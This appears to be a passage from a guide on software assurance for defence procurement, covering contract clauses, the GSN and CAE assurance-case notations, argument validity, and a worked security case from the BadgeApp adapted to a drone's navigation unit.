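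The court-case objection is serious for a whole weapon system but much weaker for one critical component with a precise claim. For the drone, the contract could reasonably require an assurance case for the navigation unit and the gateway, and named practices for everything else. The committee warns that even then, acquisition staff must be able to specify the level of assurance and evaluate the evidence they receive.

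### Source code and build records

The government cannot independently inspect software it has no access to, so the Department's 2017 paper calls it "crucial" to include a paragraph on delivery of the source code, libraries and frameworks. The Defense Innovation Board (2018), a panel of outside advisers, wanted every contract for purpose-built software to require delivery of the source code.

A programme may hold a copy of the code but not have the right to show it to an outside laboratory. With "unlimited rights" the government can use and share software for any purpose, and with "government purpose rights" it can share the software only for government work. The Department of War's 2026 instruction makes unlimited rights the default goal, so that other programmes can reuse the code, and government purpose rights the second choice. Contracts must also give the government access to performance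 metrics and supporting data from contractors and subcontractors.

A reviewer who has the source code also needs to know that it produced the program installed on the drone. A version of the fiscal 2018 defence authorisation bill in the US Congress would have counted revision histories, build scripts, compilers, test cases and expected test results as technical data. The final act only requires negotiators to consider, as far as practicable, acquiring what the government needs to rebuild, test and deploy the software. The bill's list is still a useful checklist for drafting a contract.

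### Known flaws, repairs and liability

In July 2022 the US House of Representatives passed a defence bill with a clause that would have required every component on a product's software bill of materials to be free of all known vulnerabilities affecting its security. ITPro's *US government set to outlaw leaky software in the military* presented the clause as a rule for the Department of Defense, but it covered Department of Homeland Security contracts. Under a large exception, a vendor could still sell flawed software if it listed each vulnerability with a plan to deal with it. One critic told ITPro that serious attackers are likely to use flaws nobody has reported yet, but the article noted that Chinese hackers had recently broken into at least six US government networks, partly through a well-known flaw. Congress left the clause out of the final act that December.

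Without the exception, a ban would apply equally to a minor flaw in code that no attacker can reach and a flaw that lets a stranger steer the drone, and any new entry in a vulnerability database could put a supplier in breach. A ranked list of flaws with repair deadlines avoids both problems.

Many contracts do not include repairs in the price. The National Academies found that the Department often treats fixing vulnerabilities as an additional cost, which delays repairs and encourages contractors to deliver minimally compliant systems. A contractor may even earn more from a flawed product, since it can charge for the fixes. The committee recommends that contracts include support for the system's expected lifetime, with service-level agreements (measurable promises, usually with penalties) for fixing vulnerabilities. For as long as the drone is in service, its supplier might promise to fix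 within ten days any flaw that exposes the navigation unit to outsiders, and to fix other flaws within ninety. Bidders would charge more for this open-ended promise, but the programme could compare their prices before choosing a supplier. It would still need rights to the source code in case the supplier goes out of business.

It is less clear who pays for the damage a flaw causes. Section 933 gave officials a year to brief Congress on contractor liability, according to Nextgov's *Defense law aims to preempt software supply chain attacks*. Nearly five years after the act, the question was still open, according to the Department's working paper. A programme might be able to sue under general commercial law if software counts as goods rather than a service, but the paper's more dependable advice is to state in the contract which faults the supplier must repair.

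The same paper argues that vendors will have too little reason to build secure software until they face penalties for faulty code. Yet its sample clause on prohibited weaknesses makes the contractor liable "only to repair the defect". If the navy lost a drone because of one of those weaknesses, the contractor would have to fix the software but not pay for the drone. Unlimited liability might drive away bidders, but a programme could ask for something in between, such as a capped payment for each missed repair deadline.

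### The software acquisition pathway

The 2017 samples were written for a traditional request for proposals, but the Department now prefers other methods. The software acquisition pathway is a set of purchasing rules for software that developers release in frequent small updates. Congress called for it in the fiscal 2020 authorisation act, and in March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made it the preferred pathway for all software development in business and weapon programmes, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* page. Programmes must show that the software is viable for operational use within a year of first committing funds, and deliver new capabilities at least annually after that. Software embedded in a weapon can follow the weapon's schedule. The plan must cover cybersecurity and intellectual property from the start.

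The Department of War's 2026 instruction keeps this preference and names two default ways of seeking suppliers. In a commercial solutions opening, the government describes a problem and companies propose answers. An "other transaction" is an agreement outside most of the normal procurement rules. Many standard clauses do not apply to it automatically, so the programme has to negotiate data rights, repair deadlines and acceptance criteria itself.

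A single acceptance milestone is also inadequate when software is released yearly, so the contract should require new evidence with each release. Fixed-price contracts give the buyer a strong reason not to change the specification, and the National Academies consider them inconsistent with the pathway. Cost-reimbursement contracts are more flexible but expose the government to more financial risk, including the cost of fixing the contractor's own mistakes unless the contract excludes it.

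Commercial sellers may refuse many of these terms. The intellectual property at stake for a software firm is the proprietary source code needed to recreate its product, according to the commentary site War on the Rocks. The Department generally buys commercial software under the same licence as the public, so a programme has little power to insist, especially if it is a small customer. It can ask to analyse the compiled program rather than the source code, although this is less precise and tends to produce more false alarms. It can also require prompt notice of serious flaws. The Department of War makes reporting of critical or actively exploited vulnerabilities a condition for deploying or continuing to use software. If the seller refuses even that, the programme can look for another product.

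## Structuring the argument of an assurance case

A supplier that has agreed to deliver an assurance case must link its claims to evidence in steps, each of which a reviewer can follow and challenge. The gateway between the drone's maintenance display and its navigation unit is a good first exercise because it does very little.

### Building the argument step by step

Tim Kelly of the University of York developed a six-step method for building such arguments. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineers' body, reproduces the method in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The steps below combine Kelly's method with NDIA's advice on evidence and assumptions.

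The argument starts with the top-level claim that nobody can install software in the navigation unit through the maintenance port unless the manufacturer has signed it. SCSC warns authors not to start too low in the argument. For example, "The gateway checks signatures" would be a poor top-level claim because it names a safeguard but not the danger.

The next step is to set the context, which is whatever a reader must know to judge the claim. For the gateway, this includes the hardware and software versions and the meaning of "signed" (the software carries a valid digital signature made with the manufacturer's secret key). It also includes the assumed attacker, who may control the display but has not opened the navigation unit's case. The context applies to everything beneath the claim, so no subclaim may rely on the display being trustworthy.

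Then choose a basis for dividing the claim. An author might divide it by component, by threat or by the stages of a process. Loading software is a process, so the author can follow a file from the display to the navigation unit and ask what has to be true along the way. This gives three subclaims:

- Route: software from the display can reach the navigation unit only through the gateway.
- Check: the gateway's check accepts a file only if it has a valid signature made with the manufacturer's key.
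- Key: nobody except the manufacturer can sign with that key.

The author must also explain why these three subclaims are enough. As *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) points out, confidence in a claim depends on this justification as well as on the subclaims. A plausible first attempt might be that an attacker has no way in if they cannot go round the gateway, get an invalid signature past the check or produce a valid one. This argument has a gap, which a later part of this section explains.

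A team that sets its criteria for evidence before collecting any is less likely to accept whatever turns up. If an argument requires "thorough testing", NDIA wants the author to define "thorough", for example as tests of every function and every branch in the code, plus fuzz testing (feeding the program large numbers of malformed inputs). The gateway needs high assurance, so the supplier might add a mathematical proof that the check works. Early in a project most of this evidence does not exist, so the first version of the case lists what the team will have to produce. The programme manager can budget from that list and see which claim would be weaker if they cut an item.

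As evidence arrives, each item goes under the subclaim it supports, with a reference to the relevant part of the report. If the evidence is too weak and the supplier cannot get more, SCSC advises weakening the subclaim until the evidence supports it, then revising every higher claim that depends on it. For example, if the proof covers only files of up to 100 megabytes, the top-level claim can cover only those files until the gateway rejects larger ones.

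Finally, an assurance case should list its assumptions. Each needs a justification and someone to check that it stays true. For example, the drone's crew chief could inspect the seals on the navigation unit before every flight. In NDIA's example, a system must stay off the internet, so the installation instructions forbid a connection and monthly scans check for one.

Some projects already have many test reports before anyone asks for an assurance case. SCSC describes working upwards from these reports by identifying what each one establishes and combining the findings until they reach the top-level claim. It recommends this only to experienced authors. NDIA suggests working both down from the claim and up from the evidence, then comparing the results to find missing evidence.

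### Toulmin's model of argument

The main notations for assurance cases owe much to the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), he held that formal logic was a poor model of how people argue in practice, and he divided practical arguments into six parts. Suppose a test team sends the gateway 50,000 forged files and it rejects them all. In Toulmin's terms, the argument would be:

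- Claim: the check accepts only files with a valid signature.
- Data: it rejected all 50,000 forgeries.
- Warrant, the rule that leads from the data to the claim: a check that rejects so many varied forgeries will reject others.
- Backing, the reason to trust the warrant: the forgeries covered every published way to fake a signature.
- Qualifier, the strength of the conclusion: "presumably".
- Rebuttal, the circumstances in which the claim would fail: somebody invents a new kind of forgery.

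According to SCSC, Toulmin's work heavily influenced the early development of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at York in the early 1990s. GSN calls a claim a "goal" and a reference to evidence a "solution". Its "strategies" and "justifications" correspond roughly to Toulmin's warrants and backing. None of the six core symbols represents a qualifier or a rebuttal, although the 2021 version added a way to draw challenges to an argument. The other main notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), comes from the London consultancy Adelard, and its only basic elements are the three in its name.

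### The same argument in both notations

Both notations are normally diagrams, but indented text shows the structure. In CAE, the gateway argument looks like this:

- Claim: nobody can install software through the maintenance port unless the manufacturer signed it.
  - Argument: follow a file from the display to the navigation unit. An attacker who fails on route, check and key has no way in.
    - Claim: software can get in only through the gateway.
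      - Evidence: wiring inspection.
    - Claim: the check accepts only files with a valid signature.
      - Evidence: proof and test report.
    - Claim: only the manufacturer can sign with its key.
      - Evidence: audit of how the manufacturer stores the key.

In GSN, it becomes:

- Goal G1: nobody can install software through the maintenance port unless the manufacturer signed it.
  - Context C1: gateway design, version 2.
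  - Assumption A1: nobody has opened the navigation unit's case.
  - Strategy S1: argument over the stages of loading a file.
    - Justification J1: an attacker who fails on route, check and key has no way in.
    - Goal G2: software can get in only through the gateway.
      - Solution Sn1: wiring inspection.
    - Goal G3: the check accepts only files with a valid signature.
      - Solution Sn2: proof and test report.
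    - Goal G4: only the manufacturer can sign with its key.
      - Solution Sn3: key storage audit.

GSN has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications, so a reviewer can quickly pick out every assumption. It also has a free public standard with rules for combining arguments from several companies. But authors have more to learn and can make more kinds of mistakes. SCSC's list of common mistakes includes presenting evidence as context and hiding claims inside strategies, where nothing can support them.

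CAE is simpler, and its argument box is an obvious place to write the reasoning. A GSN strategy only describes a step, and SCSC says it should be possible to delete every strategy without damaging the logic. This makes it easier to draw a neat GSN diagram without writing down why the subclaims are enough. The difference is not large, and ASEMS Online's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, guidance from the British Ministry of Defence, treats GSN and trees of claims as two similar techniques. A programme can reasonably choose whichever notation its suppliers already know.

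The word "assumption" can cause trouble when American and British teams work together. In GSN, an assumption is by definition a statement without support, but NDIA wants a documented reason for each one. If the crew chief's inspection records show that the seals are intact, a GSN author should turn A1 into a goal and attach the records to it.

### A standard for the contents and a format for exchange

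Part 2 of the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022), sets out what an assurance case must contain and divides it into three fields. The main field holds the top-level claim and its supporting argument, the evidence field holds the evidence items, and the report field holds a narrative introduction. Each evidence item comes with its scope, its uncertainty (including the credibility of its source) and its assumptions. The gateway's test report, for instance, would have to state which version the team tested. The case is incomplete while the main field contains a placeholder for an unwritten argument.

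The standard does not prescribe a notation, so a supplier could use either notation above if it adds a table matching the notation's terms to the standard's. The standard also sets no requirements for the quality of the contents. If a contract only cites 15026-2, the buyer will get a case with the right parts but will still need its own criteria for a good argument.

Software tools need a common format to exchange cases. The Object Management Group, an industry consortium, publishes one called the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM). A metamodel defines what kinds of item a case may contain and how they may connect. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) shows how SACM records the connections as separate items. An "asserted inference" links a subclaim to a claim, and an "asserted evidence" link connects a claim to a document. The person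 writing the case can attach the reasoning to an inference.

The word "asserted" is a useful warning that the file records only the author's belief in the link. Translating between formats also takes care. SCSC's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021) notes that SACM counts links as "elements" while GSN counts only the boxes. A buyer who wants to read the case without the supplier's software should ask for a sample file early and try to open it.

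### Must the subclaims prove the claim?

The step from subclaims to a claim can be deductive or inductive. If it is deductive, the claim must be true whenever all the subclaims are true. If it is inductive, true subclaims make the claim likely, but it may still be false.

The standards do not settle whether an assurance case needs a deductive or an inductive argument. 15026-2 defines an assurance case as giving a "sound" argument, meaning a deductively valid argument with true premises, yet it also lists the validity of the inferences as a source of uncertainty. SCSC defines an arrow between goals as an assertion that the subgoals are sufficient to establish the goal, but tells reviewers that assurance arguments are generally inductive.

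*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) argues that every reasoning step in an assurance case should eventually be deductive. An inductive step leaves room for doubts that nobody has written down. Making the step deductive requires turning each doubt into an extra premise, called a side-claim, and supporting it with evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby also expect this to help reviewers, who can look for weak points by checking whether the subclaims in each step guarantee the claim.

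SCSC's standard contains an accidental example. It compares a GSN strategy to the explanation between two lines of algebra:

- 3xy³ + 2x²y² + 5xy = 17y
- Divide both sides by y.
- 3xy² + 2x²y + 5x = 17

If y is zero, the first equation is true for every x, but the last is true only when x is 3.4. The step needs the side-claim that y is not zero.

The gateway argument has a similar gap. Suppose the gateway reads a file from the display, checks its signature, and then reads the file again to copy it into the navigation unit. An attacker who controls the display can supply a genuine file for the check and a malicious one for the copy. All three subclaims are still true: the software came through the gateway, the check accepted only a validly signed file, and nobody else used the manufacturer's key. But the top-level claim is false, because the navigation unit is running software the manufacturer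 never signed.

The missing side-claim is that the gateway passes on only the exact file that its check accepted. The claim then follows, because any software that enters through the port must have come through the gateway, so the check accepted it. It therefore has a valid signature, which only the manufacturer could have made. The supplier can also use the side-claim to decide what evidence to collect, such as a code review showing that the gateway copies the file into its own memory before checking it and installs it from there.

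When an argument divides a claim among components or hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby want evidence that the list is complete and that the claim carries over from the parts to the whole. SCSC's guidance includes an argument that a system is safe because subsystems A, B and C are safe. This argument can fail even with a complete list if the subsystems interfere with one another, as in NDIA's anti-tamper example.

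Bloomfield and Rushby accept inductive steps early in development or when a deductive step seems impossible. They suggest that software tools mark such a step with an unsupported side-claim that reads "something missing here", so that nobody forgets the gap.

The main objection to deductive arguments is that engineering arguments are defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn the conclusion even though the premises remain true. In SCSC's example, someone concludes that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the car is travelling at 80 miles per hour, then learns that the car is on a private road. An author could add "the road is public" as a premise, but another reviewer might ask whether the car is an ambulance. SCSC considers that reviewers can always, in theory, find another exception, and warns them against "chasing an unattainable deductive argument".

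*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes eliminative argumentation as a method of raising doubts about an argument and removing them one by one. These doubts, called defeaters, can concern a claim, a piece of evidence or the inference between them.

Bloomfield and Rushby ask for premises that are "reasonable or plausible", and the conclusion is then no more certain than its premises. In their approach, the private road refutes a premise but leaves the inference valid. A critic could reply that this only moves the doubt to the premises, since an author can make any step deductive by adding "and nothing else can go wrong". The side-claim therefore needs its own evidence, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a hazard analysis.

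The value of making a step deductive depends on the claim. An engineer can read the gateway's code and account for everything that happens between the check and the installation, so a deductive step is worth the effort there. The drone's wider claim, that no outsider can mislead the navigation unit, depends on a list of possible attacks, and no evidence can prove that such a list is complete. The side-claim is still worth writing because it shows reviewers where the argument is weakest, but making the step formally deductive does not by itself justify more confidence in the claim.

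A valid argument is also inadequate if its top-level claim is too weak. For example, a technician could load an old version of the navigation software that contains a known flaw. The top-level claim would still be true because the manufacturer signed that version.

### Reusable patterns

Many arguments differ only in their details, so authors save them as patterns with blanks. GSN has symbols for blanks, for optional branches and for branches that repeat. In SCSC's example, one template is an argument that a piece of software makes an acceptable contribution to each hazard. A table supplies the entries, such as fuel control software and the hazard of fuel starvation. A similar template could be used for every port on the drone.

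Reusing a pattern can also spread its mistakes. If the gateway argument became a template before anybody noticed the missing side-claim, every port would have the same gap. SCSC therefore wants each pattern to be documented with when it applies, which assumptions it depends on and what work remains after an author has filled it in.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a small set of building blocks to a large library of patterns. Their five "CAE Blocks" each do one job:

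- Decomposition splits a claim into claims about parts.
- Substitution replaces a claim with one about a related object or property.
- Concretion gives a vague claim a precise meaning.
- Calculation works out a value from other values.
- Evidence incorporation connects evidence to the claim it directly supports.

They also recommend developing general theories, for example about what makes a test campaign sound, separately from any one case. Specialists can then review each theory once, and later cases can refer to it.

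### Checking the structure by machine

If the author writes part of an argument in formal logic, software can check that the conclusion follows. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, describe a template for claims that every member of a set S has some property P. The author divides S into groups X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ and argues that P holds throughout each group. The argument is sound if the groups cover the whole set:

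S ⊆ X₁ ∪ X₂ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ

If every member of S is in at least one group, and every member of each group has property P, then every member of S has property P. The 
requirement that the groups cover S is a side-claim in mathematical form. Suppose S is the set of connectors on the navigation unit, and the author divides them into maintenance, antenna and data-link connectors. If the factory left on the board a test connector that belongs to none of these groups, that connector may lack P, so the overall claim may be false even though all three subclaims are true.

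Murphy and colleagues formalised their framework and verified it in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows if the groups cover the set, but a person still has to check that the list of connectors matches the circuit board.

Their example of model checking, a technique in which software explores all the states of a model, also shows the limits. The claim is that whenever the model reaches an alarm state, it eventually reaches a safe one. The argument has three subclaims: the formula correctly expresses this requirement, the tool found no violation, and a clean result justifies the conclusion. The tool's output supports the second, but the other two rest on expert opinion.

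Formal methods may help most with products that come in many variants. A drone with n optional features can have up to 2ⁿ versions, so twenty features can produce more than a million, far too many to build a separate assurance case for each. Murphy and colleagues build one case for the whole product family and work out which parts need revision when the design changes. They demonstrated this on a family of medical devices.

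Most assurance cases are written in ordinary language, which makes them harder to check. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues addressed this problem in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), as part of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Their tool records each statement as an object, a property and an environment, such as "this software", "fit for purpose" and "its intended environment". It then translates the case into logical rules. A reasoning program called s(CASP) tries to derive the top-level claim from these rules and explains any failure. The team illustrated the method on ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot.

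In one simple example, a student called Tim wants to drive a teenager to a football game. The assurance case includes an argument that Tim is a safe driver but no claim about the condition of his car. A person might notice this gap at once, but a logic program would detect it only if somebody had given it a rule that a safe journey needs a roadworthy car. Automated checks are therefore good at finding contradictions and missing support for stated claims, but, like people, they can miss an omission that nobody has thought of.

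### Modules and existing documents

Different companies may build the drone's navigation unit, gateway and ground station, and each may write its own part of the case. NDIA recommends dividing a case into modules so that changing one part does not require rewriting the rest. In GSN, a module can publish selected claims for other modules to cite without repeating the supporting argument.

An author who cites a claim from another module is also asserting that the two contexts are compatible. Suppose the gateway supplier argued that only signed software gets through, but assumed that nobody had tampered with the display. The drone's case allows for a tampered display, so it cannot rely on the supplier's claim, even if that claim is well supported in its own module. Whoever joins the modules needs to compare their assumptions as well as their claims.

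SCSC allows a supplier to publish only the claims and context that others need and keep the rest of the argument private, for example to protect its intellectual property. A buyer who accepts this cannot check the reasoning, so the contract should require the full argument for a critical component such as the gateway.

NDIA allows a programme to spread an assurance case over existing documents, provided that a reader can trace every claim to its argument and every argument to its evidence. For example, engineers could tag certain entries in the requirements list as assurance claims and hyperlink each one to an argument, perhaps in a risk plan, which would then link to the test results. NDIA wants the project's work plan to include this tracing, since otherwise nobody may have time to do it.

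This saves the team from maintaining a second copy of everything, but it makes gaps in reasoning easy to miss. A requirement linked directly to a test report provides a claim and some evidence, but doesn't explain why the test is enough. For the gateway, the link from "only signed software gets in" to "signature tests passed" would work, but it wouldn't reveal that the file is read a second time. Each link therefore needs at least a sentence of argument, including any side-claims. The evidence also needs a unique identifier and version control, so that the link still leads to the report the author read.

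## A complete security assurance case, worked through

The gateway argument covers a single port. A case for a whole system must also cover its other functions and how people build, run and update the software. Wheeler turned such a case, from a real web application, into a pattern for the Pentagon.

The application is the BadgeApp, which open-source software projects use to report how they work and to earn a badge if they meet the criteria. OpenSSF, a security foundation managed by the Linux Foundation, runs it today. *Getting an OpenSSF Baseline Badge with the Best Practices Badge System* (Wheeler, 2026) describes its support for a new three-level security checklist. The BadgeApp has little in common with a weapon, but it is a useful example because its developers publish the full case alongside the source code, so anyone can check the steps. Wheeler wrote the case himself, using only a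 drawing program and a text editor.

### The top-level claim and its two branches

The top-level claim is that the "system is adequately secure against moderate threats". It has two subclaims, which Wheeler draws in the claims-arguments-evidence notation. In outline:

- Requirements branch: the developers have identified the security requirements, and the system's functions meet them.
  - Confidentiality: passwords, email addresses and other non-public data stay private.
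  - Integrity: only authorised people can change the data or the official version of the program.
  - Availability: the site recovers quickly after a flood of hostile traffic, and there are several backups.
  - Access control: the site establishes who users are and what they may do.
  - Assets and threat actors: the developers know what they are protecting, and from whom.
- Process branch: the developers deal with security in every life-cycle process.
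  - Technical processes: requirements, design, implementation, integration and testing, deployment and operation, and maintenance.
  - Other processes: contracts, staff, infrastructure and project management.

Each branch covers failures that the other could miss. If the case had only the requirements branch, the developers could show that the login page blocks unauthorised users even though a programming error elsewhere lets an attacker read the database without logging in. If it had only the process branch, skilled developers could carefully build a site that displays every user's email address, because nobody had decided that the addresses were private.

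Wheeler concedes that an author could omit the separate process branch and argue each requirement in full. But the author would then have to repeat under every requirement that the design follows sound principles and that the developers have dealt with common programming errors. Wheeler prefers to argue such points once, which also makes the case easier to update. However, this makes some dependencies harder to see. If the team stopped using a code analysis tool, the argument that email addresses stay private would become weaker, but nothing in that part of the requirements branch would change.

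### Keeping email addresses confidential

The BadgeApp needs email addresses to contact people about their badges, and some users log in with them. The claim is that the site reveals an address only to its owner and to administrators, whom the case treats as trusted. Wheeler lists four ways in which an address could get out:

| Route | Why it is safe | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing email | Each message goes to one user, sometimes with a copy to an administrator | The code and templates that produce the messages |
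| User pages | The address appears only if the viewer is its owner or an administrator | Four automated tests |
| Summary of reminders | Only administrators can open it | One automated test |
| Password reset form | The form contains the address, but opens only with a secret code that the site has sent to that address | An automated test of password resets |

The argument also covers unusual situations. If the administrators had to tell all users about a break-in, the program would send each user a separate message, so nobody would see the other recipients. Anyone who has the secret code for resetting a user's password can already read that user's email, so they learn nothing new from the form.

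The four tests of user pages are negative tests, which check that the site refuses a request. Two request the page without logging in, and two request it while logged in as a different user. In each pair, one test requests an ordinary web page and the other requests a version for programs. These tests don't cover the rest of the site, so the argument depends on the list of routes being complete.

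Wheeler therefore includes a command that searches the source code for places that use a user's email address. Reviewers can rerun it after every update, which makes it much better evidence than a statement that somebody checked. But the command finds only lines in which "user" comes before ".email", so it could miss code in which a programmer had called the user "owner" and written "owner.email".

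The list also omits a partial leak. The BadgeApp shows pictures from an outside service, Gravatar, and the link to each picture includes a hash of the user's email address (a fixed-length code calculated from it). Anyone who suspects that an account belongs to a certain address can hash that address and compare the two. Wheeler discusses this in the process branch, so someone who read only the email argument would miss it. He explains there that the site provides these links only for users who have a Gravatar picture.

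The developers also prepare for mistakes. They encrypt the stored email addresses and never give the database system the keys, so a thief who copied the database could not read the addresses. They also forbid storing them in the server's caches (saved copies of pages), in case the site shows someone the wrong copy.

### Changing data only with authorisation

Users can change only project entries and user entries through the application. The application accepts four kinds of request to edit or delete a project. Before an edit, it checks that the user has the right to edit that project, and before a deletion, it separately checks that the user controls the project. Requests to edit or delete a user account must also pass a check.

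The evidence is ten automated tests and the names of these checks in the code. In each test, someone who has not logged in, or who is the wrong user, tries to make a change and fails. A reviewer can see in the code that the check comes before the action, and the tests confirm that the check works. Neither the code checks nor the tests rule out another way to reach the data. Wheeler states that users "cannot invoke any other method", but a reviewer would have to confirm this by inspecting how the program directs incoming requests.

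Somebody could also bypass the application and change the database directly. Wheeler replies that only the few administrators with access to the hosting platform can do this, and that the platform checks who they are. The claim therefore depends on the outside company that runs the platform. The process branch has an item on evaluating that company, but the authorisation argument does not refer to that item.

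The real case presents this argument as text, which is easier to maintain than a diagram and satisfied the people who had to accept the case. Wheeler drew it as a diagram to show the alternative. He recommends diagrams for the overall structure and text for the details.

### Ordinary programming mistakes

The implementation part of the process branch deals with programming mistakes. Ideally, Wheeler writes, developers would prove the software correct mathematically, but in many cases this costs more than it is worth. He argues instead that most vulnerabilities at this stage come from common types of error or common misconfigurations, so countering these greatly reduces the risk. His argument has four parts:

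- Common weaknesses: the developers address every item in the 2013 and 2017 editions of the OWASP Top 10, a widely reviewed list of flaws in web applications. Combining the editions gives 13 items. One is injection, in which a program mistakes an attacker's input for a command.
- Misconfigurations: they apply the whole of the most relevant security guide for their programming framework.
- Hardening: they add protections that would be unnecessary if everything else worked, such as forcing encrypted connections and limiting how quickly a visitor can send requests.
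- Reused software: they review components before using them, make sure that they have the authentic version, and keep track of them with a package manager.

Wheeler does not claim that his list of weaknesses is complete. He writes that the best list would come from decades of experience with the same system, which few projects have. The full CWE catalogue is too large to use as a starting point. He therefore chooses a short list that many experts have reviewed, and relies on hardening to limit the damage from flaws not on it.

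This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but he gives no figure for how many vulnerabilities fall outside the common types. Suppose the list covers 90 per cent of a program's flaws and the developers remove them all. A program that started with fifty flaws would still have five, any one of which may be enough for an attacker.

Other parts of the process branch reduce the number of flaws introduced. The developers examined each major component of the design for six kinds of attack, such as impersonating a user or tampering with data. They wrote the program in Ruby, a language that prevents many memory errors from becoming vulnerabilities. Project policy requires the automated tests to execute at least 90 per cent of the program's statements, and the tests execute all of them.

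The BadgeApp's own badge is partly circular evidence, because the BadgeApp issues the badge and a project's own developers supply the information for it. Wheeler also warns that a list of processes can distract from results. For example, a procedure for hiring and evaluating programmers does not show that the key programmers know how to write secure software.

### The same case for a drone's navigation unit

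Wheeler gives a second version of the implementation branch for embedded software, the kind built into devices such as weapons. The table applies it to the drone's navigation unit. The rows on weaknesses and hardening come from his version, and the others are an invented adaptation.

| Part of the case | BadgeApp | Navigation unit |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Almost all data is public | Mission data and secret keys stay private even if an enemy recovers the drone |
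| Integrity | Only authorised users change entries | No outsider can shift the reported position unnoticed, and only signed software can be installed |
| Availability | The site recovers soon after an attack ends | The unit keeps working during an attack, or a backup takes over |
| Common weaknesses | 13 items from the OWASP lists | 13 classes from the National Security Agency's Center for Assured Software |
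| Hardening | Encrypted connections, limits on requests | Protections against memory errors |
| Maintenance | Developers update the live site quickly | Technicians install tested updates between flights |

The availability claim needs the largest change. A website can be offline for an hour without much harm, but a drone needs its position throughout the flight. The BadgeApp's evidence of availability, such as its ability to rent more computers from a cloud provider, therefore can't be reused for an aircraft. NDIA's *A Path Towards Cyber Resilient and Secure Systems* (2016) explains that in 2015 the Pentagon added cyber attack to its mandatory survivability requirement, under which a system must maintain its critical capabilities in the threat environment it will face. Operational tests in fiscal 2012 and 2013 had uncovered more than 400 cyber vulnerabilities, about half of them serious enough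 to allow a debilitating compromise.

The evidence from the programming language is also lost. Embedded processors often have little memory and must respond within strict time limits, so developers tend to use languages such as C and C++. A program in these languages that receives an overlong message may write past the space reserved for it and overwrite other data, which can let an attacker take control. Wheeler suggests compensating with several code analysis tools, strict compiler warnings and fuzz testing. *Arguing Security* (Goodenough, Lipson and Weinstock, 2014) contains a partly developed argument about these buffer overflows that a supplier could use as a starting point.

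The OWASP lists cover web applications, so Wheeler replaces them with classes that include buffer handling, number handling and malicious logic. A programme can also rank weaknesses by their effect on its mission. For the navigation unit, a flaw that lets an attacker change data would probably rank above one that lets them read it.

Hardening can conflict with availability. The hardening in Wheeler's version includes a stack canary, a value placed in memory so that the program can detect an overflow and stop before the attacker takes control. A web server can restart with little harm, but a navigation unit that stops in flight no longer provides a position. The supplier therefore needs another subclaim, perhaps that the unit restarts or a backup takes over within five seconds, supported by test results from the real hardware.

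Another measure is to have the compiler wrap any number that grows too large round to the other end of its range. This prevents unpredictable behaviour, but the resulting position could still be wrong.

A case for an embedded system must also show that the protections in the design work in the delivered product. MITRE's *Building An Assurance Case And What Is Needed To Complete These Models* (2022) describes the 2015 Jeep hack. The hackers took over the radio through a guessable password and then replaced the software in a gateway controller, which let the radio send arbitrary commands to the rest of the vehicle. The controller's software came with a checksum, a number for detecting altered files, but nothing used it.

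A design document that mentioned the checksum would have been misleading evidence. Better evidence would come from loading altered software into a finished controller and checking whether the controller rejects it. Even a working checksum is weak protection, because an attacker who alters the software can usually calculate a new one. A digital signature is stronger because the attacker would also need the manufacturer's secret key.

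### What a nation-state attacker adds

Wheeler designed the pattern for moderate assurance, which is not enough against a nation state. For the navigation unit, the first change is to replace "moderate threats" in the top-level claim with a description of the expected attacker. Several of the lower-level arguments are then too weak to support the new claim.

The argument from common mistakes loses the most force when the attacker is an intelligence service, which can spend years looking for an uncommon flaw in one weapon. Removing common flaws gives much more protection against attackers who try familiar techniques and move on to an easier target. Wheeler notes that mathematical proof is becoming more practical for small systems that need very high assurance. The unit's position calculation and the gateway's signature check may be small enough to prove.

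The BadgeApp case also assumes that its administrators are trustworthy. A foreign intelligence service might bribe or impersonate one, so the navigation unit's supplier should show that no single employee can both change and sign the software. The supplier must also consider that someone may have altered components before delivery. The BadgeApp's developers can do a basic review of a reused component, such as checking its supplier's website for signs of trouble, but a capable attacker would make the website look normal. For critical systems, Wheeler includes the Pentagon's method for finding critical components and countering malicious ones. If reviewers cannot examine a component well enough, he suggests restricting what it can do or replacing it.

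A programme can start looking for such attacks before any software exists. Wheeler recommends a cyber table top, an exercise similar to a war game in which one team plans the military mission and another plans cyber attacks against it. On the drone, the attacking team might notice that the maintenance display is an easier target than the satellite signals. The exercise can reveal overlooked threats, but it cannot show that the finished unit resists them.

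### What the case leaves unproved, and why there are so few others

Wheeler calls the pattern "not enough for a real system" until its users add their own requirements. He sees no reason for another system's case to look exactly like his. He does not insist that the BadgeApp is adequately secure, and acknowledges that readers "may or may not agree" that its case is appropriate.

Readers have few other cases to compare it with. Wheeler explains that many owners treat their security cases as highly confidential. This is understandable, because an attacker could learn from a good case which assumptions the defence depends on. When he announced the paper, Wheeler (2019) said the lack of public examples made it hard to start a case. One of the few he could name was a 2009 paper by Stephen Blanchette of the Software Engineering Institute about an unnamed defence system. He found it "extremely instructive"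 but very specific to that system.

The unnamed system was probably Future Combat Systems, the US Army's planned family of networked vehicles, drones and sensors, which the Pentagon cancelled in 2009. *A Technique for Evaluating Complex System of Systems Designs* (Blanchette and Crosson, 2010) describes assurance cases from that programme and refers readers to the 2009 paper for more detail. Both papers organise the argument by key performance parameters, the capabilities a system must have, and use almost identical rules for colouring claims red, yellow or green according to risk. The Software Engineering Institute had also tried security and reliability cases on the programme (Software Engineering Institute, 2008).

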